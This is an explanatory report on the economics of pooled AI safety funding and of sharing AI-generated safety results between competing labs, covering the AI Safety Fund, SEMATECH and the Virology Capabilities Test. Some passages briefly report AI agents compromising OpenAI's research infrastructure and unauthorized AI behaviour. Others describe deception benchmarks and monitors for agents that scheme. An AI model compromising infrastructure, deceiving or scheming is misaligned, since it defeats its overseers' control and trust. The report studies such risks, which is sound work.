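# Pooled AI safety funds and the sharing of AI-generated safety results between competing companies

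## Background: safety research at competing AI companies

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to limit the harm they can do. Much of it takes place inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computing power. They build their models in broadly similar ways and face many of the same safety problems, so a solution that works at one company has a fair chance of working at another.

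### What safety research produces

This work produces safety results, which include findings, methods, datasets, tests and tools. Some of the tests measure deception, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner define in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* as a model "stating something it privately knows to be false when pressured". One such test is MASK, a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. To separate lying from ignorance, a test of this kind has the model answer a question once when nothing favours a false answer, and again when the truth would be awkward. The model counts as deceptive if it switches to a falsehood under pressure, and as mistaken if it gives the same wrong answer both times.

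Testing a model produces a score but does not change the model. To make the model deceive less, researchers need a training method that adjusts its weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output). The method specifies the training examples, the quantity that training should increase or decrease, and the settings of the run. It must also keep the model useful, because a model could avoid lying by refusing every question. Chen and colleagues therefore reject any method that significantly lowers a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

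A safety result can also be bad news. OpenAI disclosed in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it under tighter restrictions. Such a report is useful even without a remedy, because other labs that run similar agents learn what to look for. According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, OpenAI has promised to publish regular reports of unexpected or unauthorized AI behaviour, and began with six.

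### AI systems as safety researchers

Until recently, people did almost all safety research, and its pace was limited by their time. A researcher proposed a method, ran an experiment, checked whether the method still worked in new situations, and started over. AI agents can now carry out these same steps. An agent is an AI model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as web search and a programming environment.

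Chen and colleagues built a system from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 in which each agent searches the literature, ranks a few candidate methods for addressing a given failure, and writes up its first choice as a short paper before it has any results. After an automated monitor approves the code, the agent trains a small model for about half an hour and sends it to a separate evaluator for scoring. It then posts the outcome where the other agents can read it and moves on to the next idea. People chose the failures, assembled the benchmarks and wrote the rules, while the agents did most of the remaining work.

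An AI-generated safety result is one for which AI systems did most of the work of proposing ideas, running experiments and writing up the research. A scale from the research group Epoch AI helps to make "most" more precise. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A result starts to count as AI-generated at roughly level 4.

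Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to place 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at level 5. These figures cover all its AI research, most of which aims to make models more capable. Soni reports that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing and about 12% of the computing for research that AI carried out. Both shares are underestimates because Anthropic counted work as capability research if it served safety and capability equally.

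OpenAI instead measures how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026) gives the figures from the company's November report. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

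In the same report, OpenAI's safety-monitoring researchers credited people with every idea they named for the company's two latest models. This suggests that agents at OpenAI were carrying out safety ideas more than conceiving them, whereas the agents of Chen and colleagues did both. A company that receives a result from a rival should find out whether a person or an agent worked out the idea, because if a person did, one human has already thought it through.

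The labs are likely to go further in this direction. OpenAI cites progress on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, as one reason for automating research. Cost is also an incentive. Chen and colleagues put an agent's model use at roughly $4 an hour, excluding the cost of the chips on which it trains other models, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

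### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, is the main body through which frontier labs cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the FMF's *Membership* page lists only these six companies. No Chinese developer is a member, which limits the reach of any arrangement among them.

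The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three mandates: to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of frontier AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum covers less than safety research as a whole, concentrating on severe risks to the public, mainly from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Members fund it through fees and commit to at least three years of financial support. It is small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing a separate standards body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

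### Paying for research and passing on its results

Economists call something a public good if one party can use it without leaving less for others, and if it is hard to keep anyone from using it. A published test for deception meets both conditions. Google can run it on its models without limiting Anthropic's use of it, and once the test is on the web, nobody can stop OpenAI from running it too.

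Free riding means benefiting from a public good while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose a test would cost $3 million to develop and would be worth $1 million to each of five labs. If the labs shared the cost, they would gain $2 million in total. A lab that paid alone would lose $2 million. Every lab does best if the other four pay, but if each waits for the others, nobody develops the test.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a wider version of this problem. A company pays for developing AI carefully and may lose its lead by doing so, while part of the benefit goes to people who never buy its products. This gives companies a reason to invest less in safety than would be best for society. Askell and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that companies are driven solely by profit, though they say they do not find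 this plausible. Customers who prefer safe products and employees who care about their work's effect on the world push companies to invest more in safety.

The phrase also appears in a dispute over model copying. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American labs by training its models on the outputs of theirs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. In that dispute the developer wants to stop its rival from using the outputs at all, whereas a lab that produces a safety result may be content for others to use it and object only to paying the full cost.

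A safety result becomes a public good only once it is disclosed, because until then its owner can exclude everyone else by keeping it secret. Funding research and sharing its results are therefore separate problems, although people often confuse them. The Frontier Model Forum's founders addressed them separately. *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, from October 2023, reports that the founders and several philanthropic partners committed more than $10 million to the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. The announcement also describes a process, then still under development, for labs to tell one another about vulnerabilities, dangerous capabilities and ways to contain them.

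Pooled funding and the sharing of results address different problems. A grant to a university does not get a lab to release results held on its own servers. Even a lab that has fully funded a result may withhold it, because release could reveal secrets, help a rival's products or raise antitrust questions. AI-generated results probably make sharing a larger problem relative to funding. If agents make research cheaper, it becomes easier to fund (computing costs permitting), but somebody has to check, clear and send more results. Chen and colleagues already found that their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning them.

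In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI called on frontier labs to share safety research. This recommendation leaves open exactly what one lab would send another.

### The forms in which a result can travel

The most familiar form is a paper, which people can read quickly and the owner can edit before release. But recipients can't run a paper, and if it omits a training setting or data preparation step, they may be unable to reproduce the result. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues use a second monitor to compare each agent's paper with its code and reject the method if the paper lacks a detail readers would need.

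Sharing code resolves most such ambiguities. However, the code tends to depend on a company's internal software, so it may not work elsewhere, and it can reveal how the company trains its models. Running a program written by a competitor's AI is also a security risk, so the recipient needs to review it first.

The contents of a dataset may themselves be dangerous. The FMF's annual report describes two datasets that the AI Safety Fund paid for. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions that test whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses, and its developers make it available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The other, a set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, was still unreleased in December 2025, pending a review of whether publication could help someone do harm. Test questions also become less useful if they get into a model's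 training data, because the model can then score well from memory.

A lab can also send the weights of a trained model, which lets the recipient examine its behaviour directly. No company would readily give a rival the weights of its flagship product, but much safety research uses small, openly available models. Chen and colleagues did their research in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, but their agents worked on deception in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Sharing a retrained copy of Gemma would reveal nothing about the weights of Anthropic's own models. The recipient would still have to test whether the method works on a model hundreds of times larger.

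The last form is a transcript of the AI's work, including everything it read, tried and abandoned. Such records hardly existed when people did the research. A transcript can answer some of the questions that one would otherwise ask a colleague who had done the work. It is probably also the most revealing form, since an agent inside a lab may quote internal documents or mention unreleased models. Mint reports that a monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those cases reach a human reviewer. With so many transcripts, a lab that wanted staff to read them before release would have to choose very few.

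### From funding to exchange

For companies that want both more research and more sharing, the first question is whether a pooled fund would pay for anything the labs would not have paid for anyway, and the second is how to set up and run one. Once a lab's AI systems have produced a result, someone has to check it, because there is little point in negotiating over a wrong finding. The owner then decides which parts a rival may see. Lawyers can assess the arrangement under antitrust law only after that, since their answer depends on what the companies will share. If doubt remains, the companies can seek legal certainty before they exchange anything.

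## When pooled funding produces more research

A pooled fund collects money from several companies and gives it out as grants under common rules. It adds to safety research only if it pays for work that no lab would have funded on its own; otherwise it just replaces the labs' own spending. A first test uses three numbers: the cost of a piece of research (c), the benefit of the result to one lab (b), and the number of labs that could use it (n).

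Let b be the value of a research result to each lab, c the cost of producing it, and n the number of labs. A lab will pay for the work alone if b is greater than c. The labs gain as a group if n × b is greater than c, because all of them can use the same result. Pooling makes sense when the work costs more than it is worth to any single lab but less than it is worth to all of them together.

### Why voluntary contributions fall short

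Suppose a hypothetical project costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five labs. A lab that paid for it alone would lose $6 million. If the five labs split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million and have a net gain of $2 million.

Every lab gains from that deal, but voluntary contributions probably wouldn't fund the project. If the benefit is proportional to the funding, each dollar returns $2 to the group but only 40 cents to the lab that gave it, so a lab that considers only its own return gives nothing, whatever the others do. If the project is all or nothing, three labs could cover the cost at $3.33 million each and still gain a little, while the two that stayed out would gain the full $4 million. Every lab would prefer to be one of those two, but if three labs stay out, the project fails. The labs could agree that nobody pays unless all five do, but this works only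 if each lab believes the others would drop the project if it refused to pay.

Askell and colleagues treat responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it does better by defecting. A company that cuts safety work to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens its rivals', which gives them a reason to cut too. Once all of them have cut safety work, they are in roughly the same order as before, but their systems are more dangerous. The argument assumes that coming first is an advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, partly because they can free-ride on the leader's research.

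They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, have not raced to the bottom on safety. The explanation they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and customers make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. In the terms used here, those pressures raise b, and if b exceeds c, a lab will pay for the research even without a fund.

### What changes when AI systems do the work

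If AI systems do most of the work and the cost falls from $10 million to $3 million, while the benefit stays at $4 million per lab, any one lab would gain $1 million by paying for the research alone. It would gain more if a rival paid and published, so the labs may still wait for one another, but each would rather pay than go without the result. It is still uncertain whether the lab that does the work would share the result.

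| Illustrative case | Total cost | Total benefit | Net gain to the five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost is $10 million and nobody pays | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost is $10 million and five labs pool | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Cost is $3 million and each lab repeats the work in secret | $15 million | $20 million | $5 million |
| Cost is $3 million and one lab does the work and shares it | $3 million | $20 million | $17 million |

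At the lower cost, sharing is worth $12 million to the group, all of it saved by the four labs that no longer have to repeat the work. The owner has already spent its $3 million and gets none of that saving, so it needs another reason to send the result to a rival.

Pooling can still be worthwhile when research becomes cheaper. A project with the same benefits that used to cost $40 million was not worth buying even for five labs together. If AI systems cut its cost to $12 million, it becomes worth buying jointly but is still too expensive for one lab. As research costs fall, a fund should therefore keep moving towards larger projects and leave the ones that have become cheap to the labs.

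### When a lab gains by sharing

Even without payment, a lab gains from sharing a safety result if it benefits more from its rivals being safer than it loses by helping them compete.

A company has reason to want safer rivals, because an accident at one lab could bring regulation or public anger down on all of them, and a large enough catastrophe would ruin them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the second possibility with three labs that race for a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab stood to win. The paper assumes a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe at racing speed is 75% and each lab contributes a third of the hazard.

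Gan's formulas allow a rough calculation of the value of sharing safety results, though he does not study sharing himself. If a result cuts the hazard from any lab that uses it by 10%, and only its owner uses it, the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 25% to 26.2%. If all three labs use it, the chance rises to 28.7%. Sharing thus adds nearly 10% to the owner's expected winnings, about twice the gain from the owner's own use.

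Sharing also brings a competitive loss, mainly through capability spillover, the help that a safety result gives to making models more powerful or more profitable. In Gan's model, each month of lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%. If sharing a result also brought both rivals forward by a month, the owner's expected winnings would fall by about 2.5%. That is less than the gain from sharing, so the owner should still share, and the same holds for any spillover of up to about three and a half months. But if the chance of catastrophe is 25% and commercial competition is just as intense, the gain from sharing shrinks to about 2%, and a single month of spillover is enough to make secrecy the better choice. Two labs that disagree only about the size of the risk can therefore disagree about whether to share the same result.

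The calculation assumes that only the spillover changes each lab's speed, so it overstates the benefit of sharing. When Gan makes safety research 25% more productive for everyone, the risk falls from 75% to 63% if the labs keep their old speed. But the labs respond by putting more computing power into capabilities, which brings the risk back up to 66%. Shared safety results would probably lose some of their effect in the same way.

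Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation more likely, and they fit this condition well. A company benefits more from safer rivals when the shared gains or shared losses are large. It is also more willing to go first if it would lose little when others do not reciprocate. The other two factors, trust and a low reward for taking without giving, make a company more likely to get something back.

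A payment could also persuade a lab to share its results, but information is hard to sell. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains that buyers cannot know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Patents and contracts only partly help, because using information tends to reveal it. A lab offered a rival's unseen method would have to base its bid on the average value of such methods, which is a poor guide to the value of that one. Labs that swap results over a long period don't have to price each one, but they still need to trust each other.

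### Whether computing power is cheap

The $3 million price in the example can understate what a lab gives up, because serving customers, capability research and safety research all use the same chips. Suppose that $2 million of the price is for computing power, and that each dollar of it would have earned the lab $2 in another use. The project then costs the lab $5 million, which is more than its $4 million benefit, so it belongs in a pooled fund after all. The lab stops paying for the project alone once a dollar of computing power is worth more than $1.50 to it elsewhere. The low hourly cost that Chen and colleagues reported for their agents does not show whether a lab would fund such a project alone, because it leaves out the cost of these chips.

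How much a lab gives up depends on how much computing power it moves. In Gan's baseline, a lab spends half its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. Moving one percentage point from capabilities to safety sets the lab back roughly three days over an 18-month race. Raising the safety share from 5% to 20% at the expense of capabilities would set it back about two months and worsen its odds against each rival by about 14%. This fourfold increase would make safety knowledge grow only one and a half times as fast, because Gan assumes diminishing returns. The model also leaves customers' payments out of a lab's goals, so a real lab that took the chips from its customers would lose revenue that the model doesn't count.

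The assumption of cheap computing power is therefore reasonable for experiments on small models, where much AI-generated safety research takes place, but wrong for methods that must be tested by training a model at full scale. Labs could contribute chips to a pool instead of money, though the chips would cost the contributing lab just as much. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests that shared access to computing power would support smaller labs and protect safety work when resources are short.

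### Which safety work pays for itself

A fund that misjudges b will pay for research that was going to happen anyway. Much safety work makes a product better. A coding agent that does not delete its customer's files is easier to sell, and a chatbot that does not defame people attracts fewer lawsuits. A lab therefore has reason to fund this work on its own. It often has reason to keep the result to itself too, because part of the benefit comes from being more reliable than its competitors and would disappear if they all had the same method.

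*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value its safety work creates for everyone further down the supply chain. Frontier labs are suppliers that also sell their own products, so competition can push them to overinvest while their role as suppliers pushes them to underinvest.

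Companies gain least from safety work that prevents harm to people who are not their customers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Askell and colleagues add that buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot reward the company with the safer one. A disaster could also cause more damage than a company is able to pay for, which weakens the threat of liability for the worst harms.

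*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews the economics of accidents that injure third parties and concludes that competition can lead companies to take less care than is efficient when safety research is a fixed, upfront cost and its benefits spill over widely to other firms. A fixed cost is harder to justify for a company that serves only part of the market. The evidence is thin. One study of pollution control found more investment in concentrated industries, but later work contradicted it. The review also identifies insurers as another possible source of funding, since an insurer that covers several labs benefits from fewer accidents whichever lab wins.

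Arrow's argument helps rank what is left. He expected private firms to underinvest in research because it is risky, because inventors capture only part of its value, and because any number of people can use a discovery once it exists. He expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, whose only product is an input to further research. By this reasoning, the case for pooled funding is stronger for a study of why training produces deception at all than for a filter that one lab can install next month. The case is also good for a widely usable test for a dangerous capability, particularly if it mostly protects outsiders. Arrow mentioned research institutes financed by industries, governments and philanthropy as one way to organise such work.

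### When cooperation raises research effort

Even well-chosen joint research can reduce the total amount of research, because cooperating companies may decide to spend less. Economists have studied this effect mostly in research that lowers production costs. The standard model comes from *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988). In it, two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete in the market. A fraction β of the benefit of each firm's research, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), leaks to the other firm for free.

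In this model, the amount that firm 1 can profitably sell rises or falls with

(2 − β) × its own research + (2β − 1) × its rival's research.

The part of the rival's research that leaks lowers firm 1's costs, while the rest makes the rival a tougher competitor. The two effects cancel when half the research leaks (β = 0.5). If more than half leaks, each firm's research helps the other, and two firms that set their budgets together will spend more than they would separately. If less than half leaks, each firm's research hurts the other, and they will spend less together.

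With illustrative demand and research costs (bγ = 2 in the paper's notation), cooperation raises research by 78% when β is 0.8 and cuts it by 40% when β is 0.2. An erratum by d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrects the ranking for small spillovers. When β is 0.4 or less, firms that do not cooperate at all come closest to the socially best amount of research. They also point out that β tends to be higher for general, early-stage research than for applied development, and that members of an agreement can raise β among themselves by communicating better.

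This last possibility carries a risk for labs that want to exchange results. *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels* (Kamien, Muller and Zang, 1992) compared joint ventures whose members also coordinate their research spending with ventures whose members each set their own. Without coordinated spending, a joint venture produced less technological improvement and higher prices than independent research. With coordinated spending, it gave the highest combined benefit to consumers and producers when firms competed on quantity, and in most cases when they competed on price. Free riding explains the difference, because a firm that will receive everything its partners discover has less reason to discover anything itself. An agreement to share every safety result, with no commitment about how much research each lab will do, looks like a joint venture without coordinated spending.

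In these models, a company's success in cost-cutting research hurts its rivals by making it a stronger competitor. A safety result that only makes the company less likely to cause a catastrophe doesn't hurt them in this way, so cooperation on safety should raise research effort even when little would have leaked. The more a safety result also improves capabilities, the weaker this argument becomes, and cooperation could again reduce effort when little would have leaked.

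### The evidence from SEMATECH

The best-studied case of competitors funding research together is SEMATECH, a consortium that fourteen American chipmakers formed in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese producers. Its budget was about $200 million a year, just under half of it from the US Defense Department. Each member contributed 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, and could still do its own research. Member companies lent the consortium more than half of its 400 technical staff.

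*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examines whether SEMATECH membership changed how much these companies spent on research. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, SEMATECH bound its members to pay for research that benefits everyone and that each would otherwise have left to others, so spending should rise, as in the $10 million project above. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, SEMATECH spared its members from repeating one another's work, so spending should fall, as in the $3 million project. Sharing also needs a minimum contribution, since members would otherwise pay almost nothing and rely on research the others paid for.

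Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993, allowing for lasting differences between firms, good and bad years, firms' ages and past research spending. Their sample had 71 firms but only six of the fourteen members. They estimated that membership lowered research spending by about 1.4% of sales, or some $300 million a year for all members in the sample, which reduced the industry's research spending by 9%. They interpreted this as evidence that sharing let the companies obtain the same knowledge for less money. On that interpretation, the fall was a success, and the government did not need to subsidise the sharing because firms already have a financial incentive to work together.

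Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, dispute both the estimate and its interpretation. They reran the analysis with the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. One estimate, published as a fall of 1.04 percentage points, was 0.01 in their rerun. They did reproduce the corresponding estimate that gave more weight to larger firms, at 1.53, so the finding depends heavily on how much weight large firms get. Adding 46 companies and five more years of data left the estimates unstable and the margins of error wide. Flamm and Wang still think it likely that members cut their spending somewhat.

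Flamm and Wang argue that such a cut does not reveal what SEMATECH was doing. The theory of spillovers predicts that firms that commit to joint research may lower their total spending if little of that research would have leaked. But sharing does not always lower spending. If two companies split the cost of three preliminary studies, follow-up projects that neither could have justified alone may become worth doing, and total research may go up. Flamm and Wang also reject the conclusion about subsidies, because an invention can be worth more to society than to its inventor even when nothing leaks to competitors.

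Their objections about what the estimate can prove are convincing, and they matter to anyone who evaluates a safety fund. Labs that spend less on safety after joining may be avoiding duplicated work or free riding, and an evaluator can't tell which from their budgets alone. The evaluator would have to look at which studies the labs stopped and whether they still had access to equivalent results.

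Three members left SEMATECH in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had moved away from developing advanced chipmaking processes and towards grants for equipment suppliers. Most of the others stayed, and after the subsidy ended in 1996 members paid in more than they had before. Flamm and Wang regard this as the only certain evidence that a substantial portion of them found SEMATECH worth the money. But chipmakers could estimate their financial gains from membership. Intel put its savings from better production at $200 million to $300 million, against contributions of about $17 million a year. A lab that helps to prevent a catastrophe won't see the savings in its accounts, so its decision to stay in a safety fund or leave it is weaker evidence of what the fund has achieved.

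## Setting up and running a pooled fund

Companies that set up a pooled fund have to decide who pays and by what rule, who picks the grants, what kind of work qualifies, and who owns and publishes the results. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) has faced all these choices since 2023, and it had to decide again who picks the grants when its administrator closed in 2025.

### The history of the AI Safety Fund

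Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the fund on 25 October 2023 with four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt (later lists name his organisation, Schmidt Sciences) and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Earlier that year the companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their models. The Frontier Model Forum presented the fund as an important part of meeting that commitment, so it planned to focus the fund on tests for dangerous capabilities and on red teaming, the deliberate probing of a system for harmful behaviour.

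The founders had the Meridian Institute run the fund. The institute is a US non-profit consultancy that had worked since 1997 on subjects such as climate, food systems and public health. An advisory committee was to support the institute, with members from AI companies, from grantmaking and from outside the industry.

The first round began in April 2024. Twelve recipients shared $4 million for biosafety tests, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in AI. For the second round, Meridian published open calls on biosecurity and cybersecurity in November 2024 and on AI agents and synthetic media in December, with deadlines in January 2025.

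On 12 May 2025, while applicants were waiting for second-round decisions, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it would wind down, citing a shrinking pipeline of work and poor funding conditions for American non-profits. (The FMF dates the announcement to June.) Meridian planned to lay off most of its staff and close by the end of September. The FMF took over the fund, awarded the second round in November and published the grantees' names on 11 December 2025. Eleven of more than 100 applicants received over $5.2 million in total. They had waited about ten months for grants that fund at most a year of research, and by then many of the models they had proposed to study probably had successors.

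Meridian's troubles had nothing to do with AI. A new fund can prepare for its administrator failing by naming a second one in its founding documents. Otherwise the job is likely to fall to whoever is already most involved with the fund, which may well be the funders.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) put the fund's size at $12 million in its annual report. The two grant rounds total about $9.2 million, which leaves at most $2.8 million, less running costs. The FMF intends to spend the remainder on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. It has announced neither a third round nor any new contribution. In August 2026, the FMF's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed the 2023 donors, and its *Publications* page had no news about the fund after the December 2025 grants. Unless someone contributes more money, the fund will close once it has spent its balance.

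### Who pays, and by what rule

The AISF has no published rule for contributions. The FMF has announced only the total, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from the companies and how much from the philanthropists. That makes it hard to judge whether the labs overcame the temptation to wait for others to pay. If the philanthropists supplied most of the money, the labs paid for little of a good that all of them use. Amazon and Meta, which joined the FMF later, do not appear among the fund's donors, although both can use the tests it pays for.

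The sum is also small next to what the labs earn. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The whole AISF, which came from eight donors over three years, is about 0.1% of that, or less than three hours of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's operating loss that quarter exceeded its revenue, so it had no profit to draw on, but a contribution of this size would hardly change the loss.

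A formula like SEMATECH's, which took 1% of each member's chip sales, would raise more. Just 0.1% of OpenAI's sales alone would bring in $10 million a quarter, enough to replace most of the AI Safety Fund (AISF) each time.

A levy could be based on AI revenue, computing power or equal shares, and each has problems. Google, Microsoft and Amazon earn most of their money from other products, so they would have to agree on what counts as AI revenue. The computing power each company uses for training is more closely related to the risk its models create, but companies often keep it secret. Equal shares require no data but would burden the smallest member most. If the companies choose revenue or computing power, an outside accountant can collect the figures and bill each company privately, so that rivals see only the total.

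A rule should also set how long the payments last. Unlike the FMF's members, the AISF's donors have made no public commitment beyond their first pledges. A university group cannot easily hire a researcher for three years on a one-year grant when the fund may not exist to renew it.

### Who picks the grants

The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the fund invited its first grantees. This let it start making grants within about six months of its launch. But whoever draws up the invitation list has already made most of the selection, and outsiders cannot see which researchers they passed over.

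With open calls, applicants at least know the rules in advance. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, a request for proposals that Meridian issued, listed eight criteria, including the practical use of the expected results, the feasibility of the plan, the team's record, and how the researchers would get feedback from peers. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy. Meridian said the AISF was independent of its funders and promised that critical views of them would not rule out a grant. It also asked applicants for permission to pass strong proposals to other philanthropists, which is an almost free way for a fund to do some good when it has money for only about one proposal in ten.

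The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has managed the fund directly since Meridian closed, so second-round applicants wrote their proposals while Meridian was the administrator but received their grants from the FMF. The FMF's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the selection as a rigorous review but does not name the reviewers.

### What the fund pays for

The second-round calls offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects on biosecurity or cybersecurity and up to $500,000 for those on agents and synthetic media. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for realistic tests of whether models can find and exploit new vulnerabilities, and for uplift studies, which compare people with and without an AI system's help. Its *RFP* (2024) on agents invited work on proving an agent's identity, detecting tampering, and overseeing agents that act with little human involvement.

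Most of the eleven projects follow these calls closely. Apollo Research is building monitors that watch an agent from the outside for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. Morgan State University is comparing how people carry out cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology are developing a way to detect proteins that mimic biological threats. A group at the University of Toronto is studying whether AI agents can regulate one another through sanctions. None of the project titles mentions synthetic media, although it was one of the call's subjects.

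Biological and cyber risks are a sensible choice for pooled money because tests for them mostly protect outsiders. But the AISF's rules exclude other work that deserves pooled money just as much. The fund supports research on frontier models that companies have already deployed, with some exceptions such as specialised tools for designing biological molecules, and projects must finish within a year. Research under these limits is unlikely to answer the basic questions for which the case for pooling is strongest. The deployment rule also excludes research on models that a lab uses internally but has not released, although the incident at OpenAI showed that agents can do damage inside a lab too.

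### The Virology Capabilities Test

The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures whether a model can help someone troubleshoot a failed virus experiment. Laboratory work depends on practical knowledge that textbooks tend to leave out, such as what a dying cell culture looks like or which step of a protocol is likely to have spoiled it. A model that supplies this knowledge helps vaccine researchers but could also help someone trying to make a weapon.

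SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, built the test with partners. Götting, Medeiros, Sanders and colleagues describe it in *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (2025). Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to the questions, which combine text with images such as original photographs and micrographs and are meant to be hard to answer by searching the web. Each question lists statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

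The results look low partly because the scoring is strict. Expert virologists with internet access answered an average of 22.1% of the questions correctly, even though the questions were in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model at the time, scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the experts.

A high VCT score shows that a model can give expert advice, but not that a beginner could follow it in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* (June 2025) describes a study of this, funded by the FMF and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. Beginners attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with a leading AI model and the other with only the internet. If the group with AI does no better, a high VCT score is less alarming than it seems.

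Several developers have used the VCT. Anthropic and xAI have published their models' scores in the safety documents for new releases, and OpenAI has used a similar set of troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. xAI is neither an FMF member nor a donor to the fund, so it got the test without paying. This is good for public safety, since the world is better off if every developer checks for this capability.

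The AISF should share credit for the test with Open Philanthropy, whose *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) reports a $37,000 grant for a study of how a group of experts performs on the VCT. Without such a comparison, a model's score of 44% would mean little. The case still suggests that a small grant can do a lot, since the average first-round recipient received about $333,000.

### Who owns and publishes the results

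Under the second-round calls, applicants should release their work under an open-source licence unless they can show that free access would cause harm or violate privacy. SecureBio's limits on who may use the VCT fit this policy. In practice, the grantee proposes how to publish, and the fund weighs openness against danger when it decides on the grant.

It is harder to decide what to do with a finished result that turns out to be dangerous. By December 2025, the fund's set of bacterial prompts had been waiting at least six months for its hazard review. An independent board of experts in biosafety and national security decides whether and when to release the results of the laboratory study with novices.

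Reviewing results before publication is reasonable, but it also makes it easy to bury an unwelcome finding. A fund can guard against this with a deadline for the review, reviewers who do not work for the funders, and a rule that the fund must publish a summary even if it holds back the details. The grant agreement should also let the researchers keep ownership of their work, so that a company cannot take control of a test that embarrasses it.

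### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, runs a larger fund with a different design, the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK public research funders, several philanthropies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026. The total rose to £27 million, about three times the size of the AISF, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* does not list Google as a backer, though a Google researcher sits on the project's advisory board.

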